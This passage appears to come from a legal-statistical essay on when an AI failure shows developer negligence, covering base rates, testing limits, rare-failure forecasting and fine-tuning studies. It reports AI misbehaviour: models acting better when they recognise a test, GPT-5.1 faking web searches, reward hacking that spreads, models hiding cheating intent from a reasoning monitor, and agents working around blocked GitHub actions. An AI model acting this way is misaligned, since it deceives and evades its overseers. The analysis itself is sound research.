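How much the choice of group matters depends on the failure. The table below applies the two possible likelihood ratios for the Kenwood image (1.2 if it would fool most people, 15 if it looks nothing like a gun) to four groups that a seller of gun detectors might belong to. The base rates are invented.

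| Comparison group | Assumed base rate of negligence | After an alert on an image that would fool most people | After an alert on an image that looks nothing like a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that publish independent test results | 5% | 6% | 44% |
| All companies that sell gun detectors | 20% | 23% | 79% |
| Companies in their first year of selling to schools | 40% | 44% | 91% |
| Companies that ignored an earlier warning about the same error | 70% | 74% | 97% |

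If the image would fool most people, the alert barely changes the probability of negligence, so the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of group. If the image looks nothing like a gun, negligence is more likely than not in every group except the companies with published test results.

People who cannot agree on a base rate can work backward from the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 15, negligence is more likely than not if the base rate is above 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. They need to agree only on whether negligence could plausibly be rarer than that. With a ratio of 1.2, the base rate would have to exceed 45 percent, so the alert is weak evidence for anyone who did not already suspect the company.

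The table simplifies by using the same likelihood ratios in every row. Companies that publish independent test results may have fixed the most obvious errors, so both the careful and the careless among them might flag the image less often. The ratio should come from the same group as the base rate. Anyone who uses a company's test record to choose the group must not count that record again as separate evidence of care.

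When no group has usable figures, Hunt and Mostyn suggest widening or narrowing the group, using a range of probabilities, accepting a purely personal estimate, or comparing explanations without numbers. A range is the most practical option for an outsider because it shows whether the disagreement affects the conclusion.

### The gatecrasher

In the gatecrasher paradox, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised in the 1970s, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. The organizer picks one spectator at random and sues him for the price of a ticket, with no other evidence. The probability that the spectator did not pay is 0.501, yet most people think he should win. If he loses, the organizer could sue all the others on the same evidence and collect a second time from the 499 who paid. In a related puzzle that Hunt and Mostyn discuss, a bus hits a color-blind woman on a street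 where the blue bus company runs 60 percent of the buses.

Pylman (2010), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, similarly objects that section 17 has become a pure test of statistical probability, because the Institute removed the conditions that tied the accident to the particular defendant. He thinks courts should keep section 328D.

Philosophers have tried to identify what the rodeo figures lack as evidence. In 1986 Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that evidence against an individual needs a suitable causal link to the fact in dispute. If a witness testifies that the bus was blue, the color of the bus probably caused the testimony. The bus company's share of the traffic has no such link to the collision.

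David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive to a fact if it would probably have been different had the fact been different. The attendance figures would have been practically the same if the spectator had bought a ticket, so they are not sensitive to whether he paid. Enoch and his colleagues connect this to incentives, since a spectator has no reason to buy a ticket if a court will hold him liable because of what the rest of the crowd did.

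An inference from an AI failure combines evidence of both kinds. The base rate is like the attendance figures, because it would be the same whether or not this developer took care. But the failure itself can depend on care, just as Boadle's barrel would probably have stayed in the warehouse if his men had been careful. Only 5 percent of carefully developed detectors raised the alert for the image that looks nothing like a gun, so greater care would probably have prevented that alert. However, 75 percent raised it for the image that would fool most people, so that alert is hardly sensitive to care. Evidence that is more sensitive to care therefore tends to have a higher likelihood ratio.

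A strict follower of Thomson might object that nobody knows whether negligence caused the accident, since that is the point in dispute. But courts accept a witness's testimony about the color of the bus, even though the witness may be mistaken or lying and so nobody can be certain that the color caused the testimony.

Pylman's complaint would be fair against a court that relied on the base rate alone. Suppose 60 percent of companies in an industry are negligent, and a failure is equally common among careful and negligent ones. After a failure, the probability that the company was negligent is still 60 percent, and a verdict on that basis would punish it for its industry's record. Section 17 does not allow this result because it requires that the accident happen as a result of negligence, and here negligence causes none of the failures. Negligence causes more than half of the failures only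 if the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 plus 1 divided by the base rate, as in the gun detector calculation. The ratio must exceed 2 even if every company in the industry is negligent, and 6 if one in five is.

Inferring negligence from a failure when the ratio is high also gives developers an incentive to take care, because careful developers rarely have such failures and so avoid most of the suspicion.

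### Explanations instead of probabilities

The law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts mostly compare explanations. Under their theory, called relative plausibility, each side tells a story about what happened, and the more plausible story wins. In their example, a jury finds the plaintiff's story 40 percent likely and the defendant's 20 percent likely. The plaintiff would lose under a rule that requires more than 50 percent, even though the plaintiff's story is twice as likely. Pardo calls it a mistake to assume that every possibility nobody raised favors the defendant.

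Hunt and Mostyn defend the use of probability with English family cases, including one that Mostyn decided himself. In 2014 he had to determine whether a mother had turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen supply, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or nobody had turned it off. A lawyer urged him to decide first whether anyone had turned it off, and only then who.

Mostyn used sample figures to show the danger of deciding in stages. In the example, there is a 55 percent chance that somebody turned off the supply, and if somebody did, a 60 percent chance that it was the nurse rather than the mother. A judge who decides in stages treats the 55 percent as a certainty and then blames the nurse. But the probability that the nurse did it is 0.55 × 0.60, or 33 percent. The probability that the mother did it is 22 percent, and the most likely possibility, at 45 percent, is that nobody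 turned off the supply.

Another judge, Francis, used similar reasoning in 2017 about the death of a ten-year-old girl. He estimated probabilities of about 10 percent for suicide, 45 percent for an accident and 45 percent for an act by a family member, and held that the local authority had not proved its case against the family. The Court of Appeal criticized this reasoning as "pseudo-mathematical". It relied on an earlier judgment that a past event has either happened or not, so nobody can properly say there is a 25 percent chance that it happened. Hunt and Mostyn reply that when a coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is already fixed, but a person who has not looked should still give heads a probability of one half.

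Their reply is convincing on that point, since probability can describe what a judge knows as well as what will happen. Precedent also supports them against the view that a court should simply choose the best of the competing stories. When the owners of a ship called the *Popi M* blamed its sinking on a collision with an unidentified submarine, the House of Lords ruled against them. Theirs was the main explanation offered, but the judges thought it improbable, and a court can find that an event happened only if it was more likely than not.

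Allen and Pardo are nevertheless right about the possibilities nobody raised, which can change the verdict. Suppose jurors think it 40 percent likely that a company skipped its low-light tests and 20 percent likely that the image would have fooled any detector. The remaining 40 percent covers everything else, including innocent causes, such as a faulty school camera, and negligent ones, such as mislabeled training images. If half of this remainder is negligent, the total probability of negligence is 60 percent and the plaintiff should win, but if none of it is, the total stays at 40 percent and the company should win.

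Kahn and Lopatka give an example in which adding probabilities decides the case. A defendant may have failed to take precaution A, B or C, and each omission has a 30 percent probability of having caused the accident. The plaintiff cannot prove that any particular omission caused it, but the probability that one of them did is 90 percent. Res ipsa loquitur relaxes the usual requirement to name the missing precaution. This suits AI failures well, because an outsider can seldom tell which step of the development process went wrong.

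The two sides differ little in practice. Hunt and Mostyn propose that a judge look for the best explanation and then check that it is more likely than not, or compare the plaintiff's explanation with all the others combined. Allen, who reviewed their article, told them he saw little to disagree with.

### Cargo doors and roller coasters

None of these replies identifies which accidents usually result from negligence. In *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994), the law professor Mark Grady tried to work that out from the cases in which American courts had allowed the inference. He starts by separating how good a precaution must be from how often someone must take it.

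Courts use Hand's test to judge the quality of an airplane's cargo door, so its lock does not have to be as strong as possible. They use the same test to set the precaution rate, which is how often someone must inspect the door. If a second inspection before takeoff would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent, the required rate is one inspection per takeoff.

Over a career, even a reasonable inspector will forget once or twice. Grady calls such an inadvertent lapse a compliance error and argues that courts usually treat it as negligence without applying Hand's test. In *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.* (1931), a roller coaster employee had to brake each car at a curve. Once, for no known reason, he did not, and the car left the track. The court held that the missed braking was negligence in itself, without asking how many hundreds of cars he had slowed correctly.

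This is harsh, because perfect consistency takes extreme effort. Grady cites an estimate that drivers make an error about every two miles and have a collision about every 61,000 miles. Courts penalize the lapse anyway, and Grady thinks they do so because they cannot distinguish a careful person's occasional slip from a habitually inattentive person's. There are exceptions. A jury excused a Colorado lawyer who forgot to file a client's claim against a hospital in time and admitted to the jury that he had made a mistake.

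Grady argues that an accident is strong evidence of negligence when compliance errors cause many accidents of that type and few happen despite perfect care. He compares two disappearances in good weather. In one, a commercial plane vanished on its way from Alaska to Seattle, and the court allowed the inference of negligence. In the other, a crab boat sank after someone had seen it moving along easily, and the court did not allow the inference.

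An airliner carries radar, radios and backup systems, which prevent most of the crashes that care alone could not. Those systems work only if people watch the screens, check the instruments and inspect the parts, so they also create many chances for a lapse. A crab boat or a small private plane has fewer safeguards against bad luck and fewer instruments to neglect. Courts have therefore inferred negligence more readily from airliner crashes than from small-plane crashes, even though airliners are much safer. Grady expects the inference to grow stronger as most technologies mature. It weakens only if a later invention reduces lapses more than it reduces unavoidable accidents. A computer that watches the radar screen might do this.

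The details of a crash can matter more than the type of aircraft in judging negligence. A small plane carrying three men crashed in the mountains with empty fuel tanks, and its clock had stopped exactly when the fuel should have run out. The California courts found the pilot's negligence so clear that they did not leave the question to a jury.

Some economists told Grady that res ipsa is a disguised way of making defendants pay regardless of fault. He answers that this would not explain why courts distinguish airliners from small planes, or why an airline can avoid liability by proving that it took care. But he supports his own theory mainly with court decisions rather than counts of what caused the accidents, so it explains how judges ruled better than it shows that they were right.

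### Missed release checks

Grady's theory extends naturally to AI developers, though he did not apply it to them. Before each release, a developer's staff may have to confirm that the safety filter is on, compare test scores with the required minimum and read the outputs that a test has flagged. Suppose each release requires 400 such checks and a careful staff skips or misreads one in every 1,000. At least one check will go wrong in about a third of releases. Most of these lapses do no harm. If one does, it is negligence under the roller-coaster rule, even if no company in the industry has a better record.

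A failure can be strong evidence of a lapse but only weak evidence of a careless development process. Someone who says "they cannot have tested this" may be right that the company missed one check, even if it is generally careful. To show that the process was careless, a critic would need evidence that the staff missed checks more often than careful staff would, or that the list of checks was too short.

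How likely a lapse is depends on the kind of failure. Suppose that in 100,000 releases, 20 go out with the safety filter off because someone skipped or misread the check, and one does even though everyone did the job properly. A lapse then explains 20 of the 21 failures, or about 95 percent. This kind of failure resembles an airliner crash. The case of the detector that was confused by gloves, before anyone in the industry knew they could be a problem, is closer to the crab boat, because no check on the list would have caught the problem, however many the staff missed.

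Grady observes that plaintiffs often have to rely on res ipsa because a forgotten inspection leaves no trace. Unlike cargo-door inspections, software release tests usually produce a log, so a developer that ran a test can often prove it, though the log may not show whether anyone read the result correctly.

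## How heavy use changes what one failure shows

The likelihood ratio also depends on the system's exposure, which is the number of chances it had to fail, counted in units such as conversations, miles driven or images scanned. Suppose, using invented rates, that a careful developer's chatbot fails once in 100 million conversations and a careless developer's fails once in a million. Each conversation is 100 times as likely to go wrong with the careless developer's chatbot. But people who read about an AI failure in the news usually learn only that at least one conversation went wrong, and the probability of that depends heavily on exposure.

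If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 10,000 conversations, that is about 1 percent for the careless developer and 0.01 percent for the careful one, so a failure favors carelessness by about 100 to 1. Over a billion conversations, the careless developer should expect about 1,000 failures and the careful one about 10. Even the careful developer has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having none, so at least one failure is almost certain from either developer and the ratio is about 1 to 1.

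The last column of the table applies Bayes's theorem with a base rate of 10 percent.

| Conversations | Careless developer has at least one failure | Careful developer has at least one failure | Likelihood ratio | Probability of negligence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 100 | 92% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.0% | 64 | 88% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 11 | 54% |
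| 100 million | practically 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 10% |

After 100 million conversations, a single failure is much weaker evidence of negligence, because even the careful developer should expect one by then. Popular chatbots are well past that point. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. A failure with a rate of one in 100 million happens about ten times in every billion queries. A careful company with a popular product can therefore have more failures in the news than a careless company with few customers.

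### Failures that the public picks out

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 of the billion conversations at random and finds a failure. The ratio is about 100, however many other conversations took place, because the sample gave the chatbot only 10,000 chances to fail. If users instead search all billion conversations and post the worst output they find, the ratio is about 1, even if that output is identical to the one the auditor found.

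A user whose only conversation goes wrong is in the auditor's position and has strong evidence of carelessness. Now suppose a newspaper picks one failure at random from all those that happened, and it picks this user's. Its readers have almost no evidence of carelessness, and the user is in the same position after learning of the choice. The newspaper would have about 1,000 failures to choose from if the developer was careless and about 10 if the developer was careful, so it was about 100 times as likely to pick this user's failure if the developer was careful. This cancels the original ratio of 100.

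The Kenwood alert was one of thousands in Baltimore County since 2023, so the fact that at least one was false is hardly evidence against Omnilert. What the image looked like matters far more.

### Counting failures

The number of failures still distinguishes the two developers after a billion conversations. The careful developer will usually have between 4 and 16 failures, and the careless one between about 940 and 1,060. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 100, but each conversation without a failure lowers it slightly. The two effects balance at about 215 failures, and any larger number favors carelessness.

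A single failure can even be evidence of care. If someone checked all of the first 10 million conversations and found exactly one failure, that result would be about 200 times as likely with a careful developer as with a careless one, whose system should have failed about ten times. Outsiders can rarely make this argument because the public reports only some failures. Ten known failures could be all of a careful developer's failures or 1 percent of a careless developer's.

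### What a missed failure shows about testing

"They cannot have tested this" is a claim about the period before release, when the developer decides how many conversations the system has. If the developer runs n test conversations, drawn at random from the kinds users will have, the same formula gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n that the tests catch a failure that occurs in a fraction p of conversations.

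The table compares a developer that ran 100,000 tests and fixed every failure they revealed with one that ran none. The last column shows how many times as likely the failure is to reach users if the developer ran no tests.

| Failure rate | Chance that 100,000 tests catch it | Likelihood ratio in favor of no testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | 22,000 |
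| 1 in 1,000 | practically 100% | over 10^43 |

If the chatbot fails once in a million conversations, the complaint about testing is weak, because 100,000 tests would have missed the failure about 90 percent of the time. If it fails once in a thousand, the complaint is probably right.

The two largest ratios are unrealistic because they assume that a developer notices every failure its tests produce. The person or program grading the outputs may miss some. If careful developers overlook even one in 50 kinds of failure this way, the ratio cannot exceed 50. A ratio of 50 would still raise the probability of negligence from a 5 percent base rate to 72 percent.

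The formula also gives the number of tests a developer needs for a 95 percent chance of catching a failure. The chance of missing it, (1 − p)^n, must be 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n must be about 3/p. Catching a one-in-a-million failure with 95 percent probability therefore takes about 3 million tests.

Statisticians use the same result in reverse and call it the rule of three: if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This means that a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such test series. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, gives the example of a side effect that does not appear in a study of 100 people but could still affect up to 3 percent of later patients. The medical article *Probability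 of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who claim zero mortality because nobody has died in their own series of operations.

If an AI model passes 100,000 tests without a failure, that puts its failure rate below about 3 in 100,000. A billion conversations could still include up to 30,000 failures, so a developer who reports clean tests and a critic who reports hundreds of failures can both be telling the truth. A careful developer would need about 300 million clean tests to show by testing alone that its model's failure rate is below one in 100 million.

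The rule uses only the test results, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose a developer's old model fails once in 100,000 conversations and its new one has just passed 100,000 tests. Someone who treats the bound of 3 in 100,000 as the new model's actual failure rate will think it is three times as bad as the old one, although the tests gave no sign of that.

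### The limits of testing

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

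Developers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after its developers removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

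Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing could work when a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can run it very quickly. Chatbots are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. But testers must also check whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli noted that this can take much longer than producing the answer.

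Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayes's theorem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. More generally, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of t more failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). If the same formula applies to conversations, a chatbot that has passed 100,000 tests has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through a billion conversations without a failure.

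They also explained why testing brings diminishing returns. Common faults show up first, so developers fix them first, and the remaining faults are rarer and harder to find. Between the 40th and the 130th failure in one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Rare faults therefore remain in both carefully and carelessly tested products, but a common fault is a sign that the developer did little testing or tested the wrong things.

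A good record cannot prove that a developer's next product will be highly reliable. If a development method has produced five highly reliable products in a row and observers know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 6 in 7 chance that the next one will be too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Reasonable care can therefore require a developer to run the tests that are practical, but not to prove that a failure will happen less than once in 100 million conversations.

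### When tests do not resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the test inputs are a random sample of what users will enter. If users trigger a failure once in 1,000 conversations but no test includes an input that triggers it, even a million tests will miss it. For example, the developer of the gun detector that gloves confused could have tested it on any number of bare hands without finding the problem. When a common failure survives heavy testing, the developer probably chose the wrong inputs rather than too few, and that mistake is not necessarily negligent.

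Developers have traditionally tested chatbots on prompts they wrote themselves or chose for their difficulty. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried a more representative method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They randomly sampled real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted the misbehavior.

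Williams and colleagues checked the predictions against real use after release. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold between models. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts were correct in 7. But for one model, GPT-5.4, the method's estimates were no better overall than assuming that each misbehavior would stay as common as in the previous model. The method underestimated the frequency of one misbehavior 21-fold, mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use.

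The simulation also addresses the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9 percent of the traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of the real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the rule of three gives an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests, and its failure rate in real use may be higher.

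Even an audit of a representative sample can miss a new kind of failure, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehavior only if the sample contained at least ten examples. With 700,000 conversations, the audit could therefore reliably detect only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 conversations.

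GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that this new misbehavior was common enough for a simulation to have revealed it before release. Now that developers can run such simulations, they have less excuse for missing a failure that common. Outsiders can run a weaker version with public chat records. In about 64 percent of cases, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

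### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to appear in tests. They measured each test query's probability of producing a harmful output, rather than only whether it did so once. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 almost always looks safe in a single test, but it can still produce a harmful output. They used the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate how the maximum would rise as the number of queries grew.

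To see how the extrapolation works, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to shrink by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. This pattern is a straight line when −log(−log p) is plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, and they fitted that line to the ten highest values.

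They tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries about how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in about a third of cases. They never forecast for more than about 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested, and they assumed users would send the same kinds of queries as in the tests.

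In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same forecast on toxic prompts from real users, scoring how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when the tests lack a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to grant a request it should refuse, a million tests will probably include no such prompt, but ten billion uses will include about 100. If the model's behavior on common prompts contains no information about the rare ones, a better extrapolation method cannot help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to fail more predictably. In an experiment where users tried to extract a password from a small model, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold.

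Other researchers have found ways to measure these probabilities with less sampling. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful outputs. They sampled from this version and weighted each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which its developer has but most outsiders do not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities as low as one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) covers how to choose which prompts to run again when the model passed the first time and the budget is limited.

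As these methods spread, "too rare to show up in our tests" will become a weaker excuse for harms developers already know to look for. That will remain a good excuse for failures nobody had thought to define, because developers have to specify a behavior before they can forecast how often it will occur.

### What makes one failure telling

A failure is strong evidence of carelessness if a careful developer would very probably have caught it. The chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is how often the failure occurs and n is how many relevant tests the developer runs, so the chance rises with both. A failure that is easy to reproduce with an ordinary input has a high p. If it is also already known and takes little effort to test for, a careful developer would have run many relevant tests.

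The public may have picked the original failure from a billion conversations. Running the same input again helps correct for that selection because it produces new outputs that nobody picked. If the chatbot fails in eight of ten new runs, a single test with that input would probably have revealed the problem. If it fails once in 10,000 runs, a developer could have tested the same input and still missed it. Angell and colleagues found many such rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but it answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts.

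A reproducible failure can still be rare if hardly anyone enters the input that triggers it. The failure rate in real use is the share of conversations that contain the input multiplied by the chance that it causes a failure. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 asks a chatbot to convert the measurements in a recipe, and the chatbot gets 80 percent of these requests badly wrong. Testing it on 100,000 randomly sampled conversations would find about 80 such failures. If the trigger is instead a strange string of symbols that appears in one conversation in a billion and also causes a failure 80 percent of the time, the same testing would have only about a 1 in 12,500 chance of finding even one failure.

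People who reproduce a failure should therefore also try other wordings. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A failure that happens with most wordings affects far more users than one that depends on a single phrase.

Hand's test does not require precautions that cost more than the harm they would prevent, so the cost of testing matters. A program can check a million outputs for a leaked password at almost no cost. Checking medical advice may require a doctor, and at $20 per answer, 100,000 checks would cost $2 million. A leaked password is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness than an equally rare mistake about a drug dose, unless the danger to patients justifies the larger expense.

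A failure that was already known is stronger evidence of negligence than a new one, because the developer could have tested for it directly instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. Suppose gloves appear in one camera image in a million and a detector mistakes 1 percent of gloved hands for guns. In 100,000 random images, the developer has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the error. A developer that knows about the problem can run the detector on photographs of 1,000 gloved hands and has a 99.996 percent chance of seeing it.

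A developer may also have found the failure, measured its rate and released the system anyway. In that case, the failure is not evidence of poor testing, and Hand's test is the way to judge whether the release was negligent.

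## Experiments that trace bad outputs to their causes

Someone who sees only a harmful output has to guess what caused it. Researchers can test a possible cause by taking two copies of a model, changing one thing in how they train or use one copy, and comparing how often each fails. This can show that a flaw causes a kind of failure, but not that it caused a particular reported failure, because different flaws can produce the same output. It also doesn't show carelessness unless a reasonable developer would have avoided the flaw or noticed its effects before release.

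### Toxic answers from insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, several language models on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began giving toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. When training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

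Before this result, a toxic answer from a coding assistant was weak evidence that its developer had been careless, because even a careful company had little reason to suspect that training on insecure code would change the assistant's answers about other subjects. A company that screened the code for vulnerabilities for security reasons would have prevented the toxic answers by luck.

Once the failure had been published, developers could easily test for it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each, and got misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time. Even at the lowest rate, a developer that asks ten such questions has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

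An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20 percent of companies are negligent, and that every company fine-tunes a model on data that causes emergent misalignment. Before publication, no company asks the ten questions, so all of them release a misaligned model. The likelihood ratio is 1, and a toxic answer leaves the probability of negligence at 20 percent. After publication, 90 percent of careful companies and 10 percent of negligent ones ask the questions and fix what they find. They miss some cases, so 14 percent of careful companies and 90 percent of negligent ones still release a misaligned model. The likelihood ratio is now about 6.5, and the same toxic answer raises the probability of negligence to 62 percent.

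Repair may also take little effort. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that training on risky data quickly made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned, but 40 good examples then sharply reduced its misaligned answers. Under Hand's test, 40 examples are a very small burden.

Developers still cannot tell from the subject of their data whether the problem will occur. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code misaligned only the versions made for coding. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the training examples, but not their meaning, weakened the effect by 52.5 percent on average. A company that read about the problem, trained its own general-purpose model on insecure code and saw no harm could sincerely conclude that such training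 was safe.

A company can also test for the problem and get a misleading answer. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that most studies rely on a small set of questions. The measured rate of misalignment depends on those questions, on the model that judges the answers and on the score that counts as misaligned. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. Across 8 open models and 13 sets of training data, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. For these reasons, a low overall rate is limited evidence that the company was careful.

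Reasoning backward from a toxic answer to bad training data is harder still, because harmless data can have a similar effect. For *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, researchers fine-tuned models on harmless preferences and asked each model eight open-ended questions, 150 times each. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9 percent of coherent answers were misaligned (54 of 918). After training on scatological preferences, 4.5 percent were (47 of 1,039). Another study had reported 4.0 percent after training on deliberately misaligned code.

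These rates come from different studies, so they are only roughly comparable. Taken at face value, a misaligned answer is slightly more likely after training on the harmless data than on the bad code. Someone who concludes from such an answer that the developer used bad data commits the inverse fallacy.

### Cheating on training tasks

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A model can sometimes earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The US standards agency NIST notes that researchers have long known about this problem and that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. Developers therefore can't easily excuse reward hacking as unforeseeable. Researchers knew less about what else a model might learn by cheating.

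Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad examples. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that misalignment can also arise from reward hacking in production training, the kind a company uses for its actual products. A developer can therefore cause misalignment without choosing any harmful examples, by setting tasks that a model can pass by cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) lists this study among several in which cheating learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones.

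Later work reports similar results. In another Anthropic study, published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks for testing whether cheating on low-stakes tasks carries over to high-stakes ones, and its title indicates that it does.

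These results strengthen the case against a developer that ignored cheating. In early 2025, a company that noticed its model gaming coding tests could reasonably treat this as a coding problem, but by 2026 the same cheating was a warning about the model's behavior in general. If such a model later causes harm outside coding, training logs full of uncorrected cheating would be much better evidence of carelessness than the harmful act itself.

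However, a developer that knows about reward hacking may still be unable to prevent it. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intent in their reasoning, so an obvious precaution made the cheating harder to detect. The AI safety research institute MIRI describes another case in its review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). When the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Some cheating therefore survives careful development, which makes one instance limited evidence of negligence.

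### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Screening training data helps only if reviewers can see what is wrong with it, and Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where they cannot. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, they gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats", had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The numbers did not mention cats, but the student still sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal and gave answers like "Purrfect!"

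Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team later showed it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it.

An obsession with cats is harmless, but if a harmful trait passes from teacher to student in the same way, a developer could read every training example and find nothing wrong. The result therefore makes a model's bad behavior weaker evidence that its developer failed to check the data. It also gives a company that trains on another model's output a reason to test that model for unwanted traits, and to test its own model for the same traits afterward. If the student repeats a known fault of its teacher, the company will find it harder to attribute the fault to bad luck.

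The title of the 2026 follow-up attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer may be able to avoid the problem by training differently. Customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models don't have that choice, and because OpenAI does not give details of the procedure, they cannot tell whether it carries this risk. The same inherited fault would then be weaker evidence against such a customer than against a company that chose its own training method.

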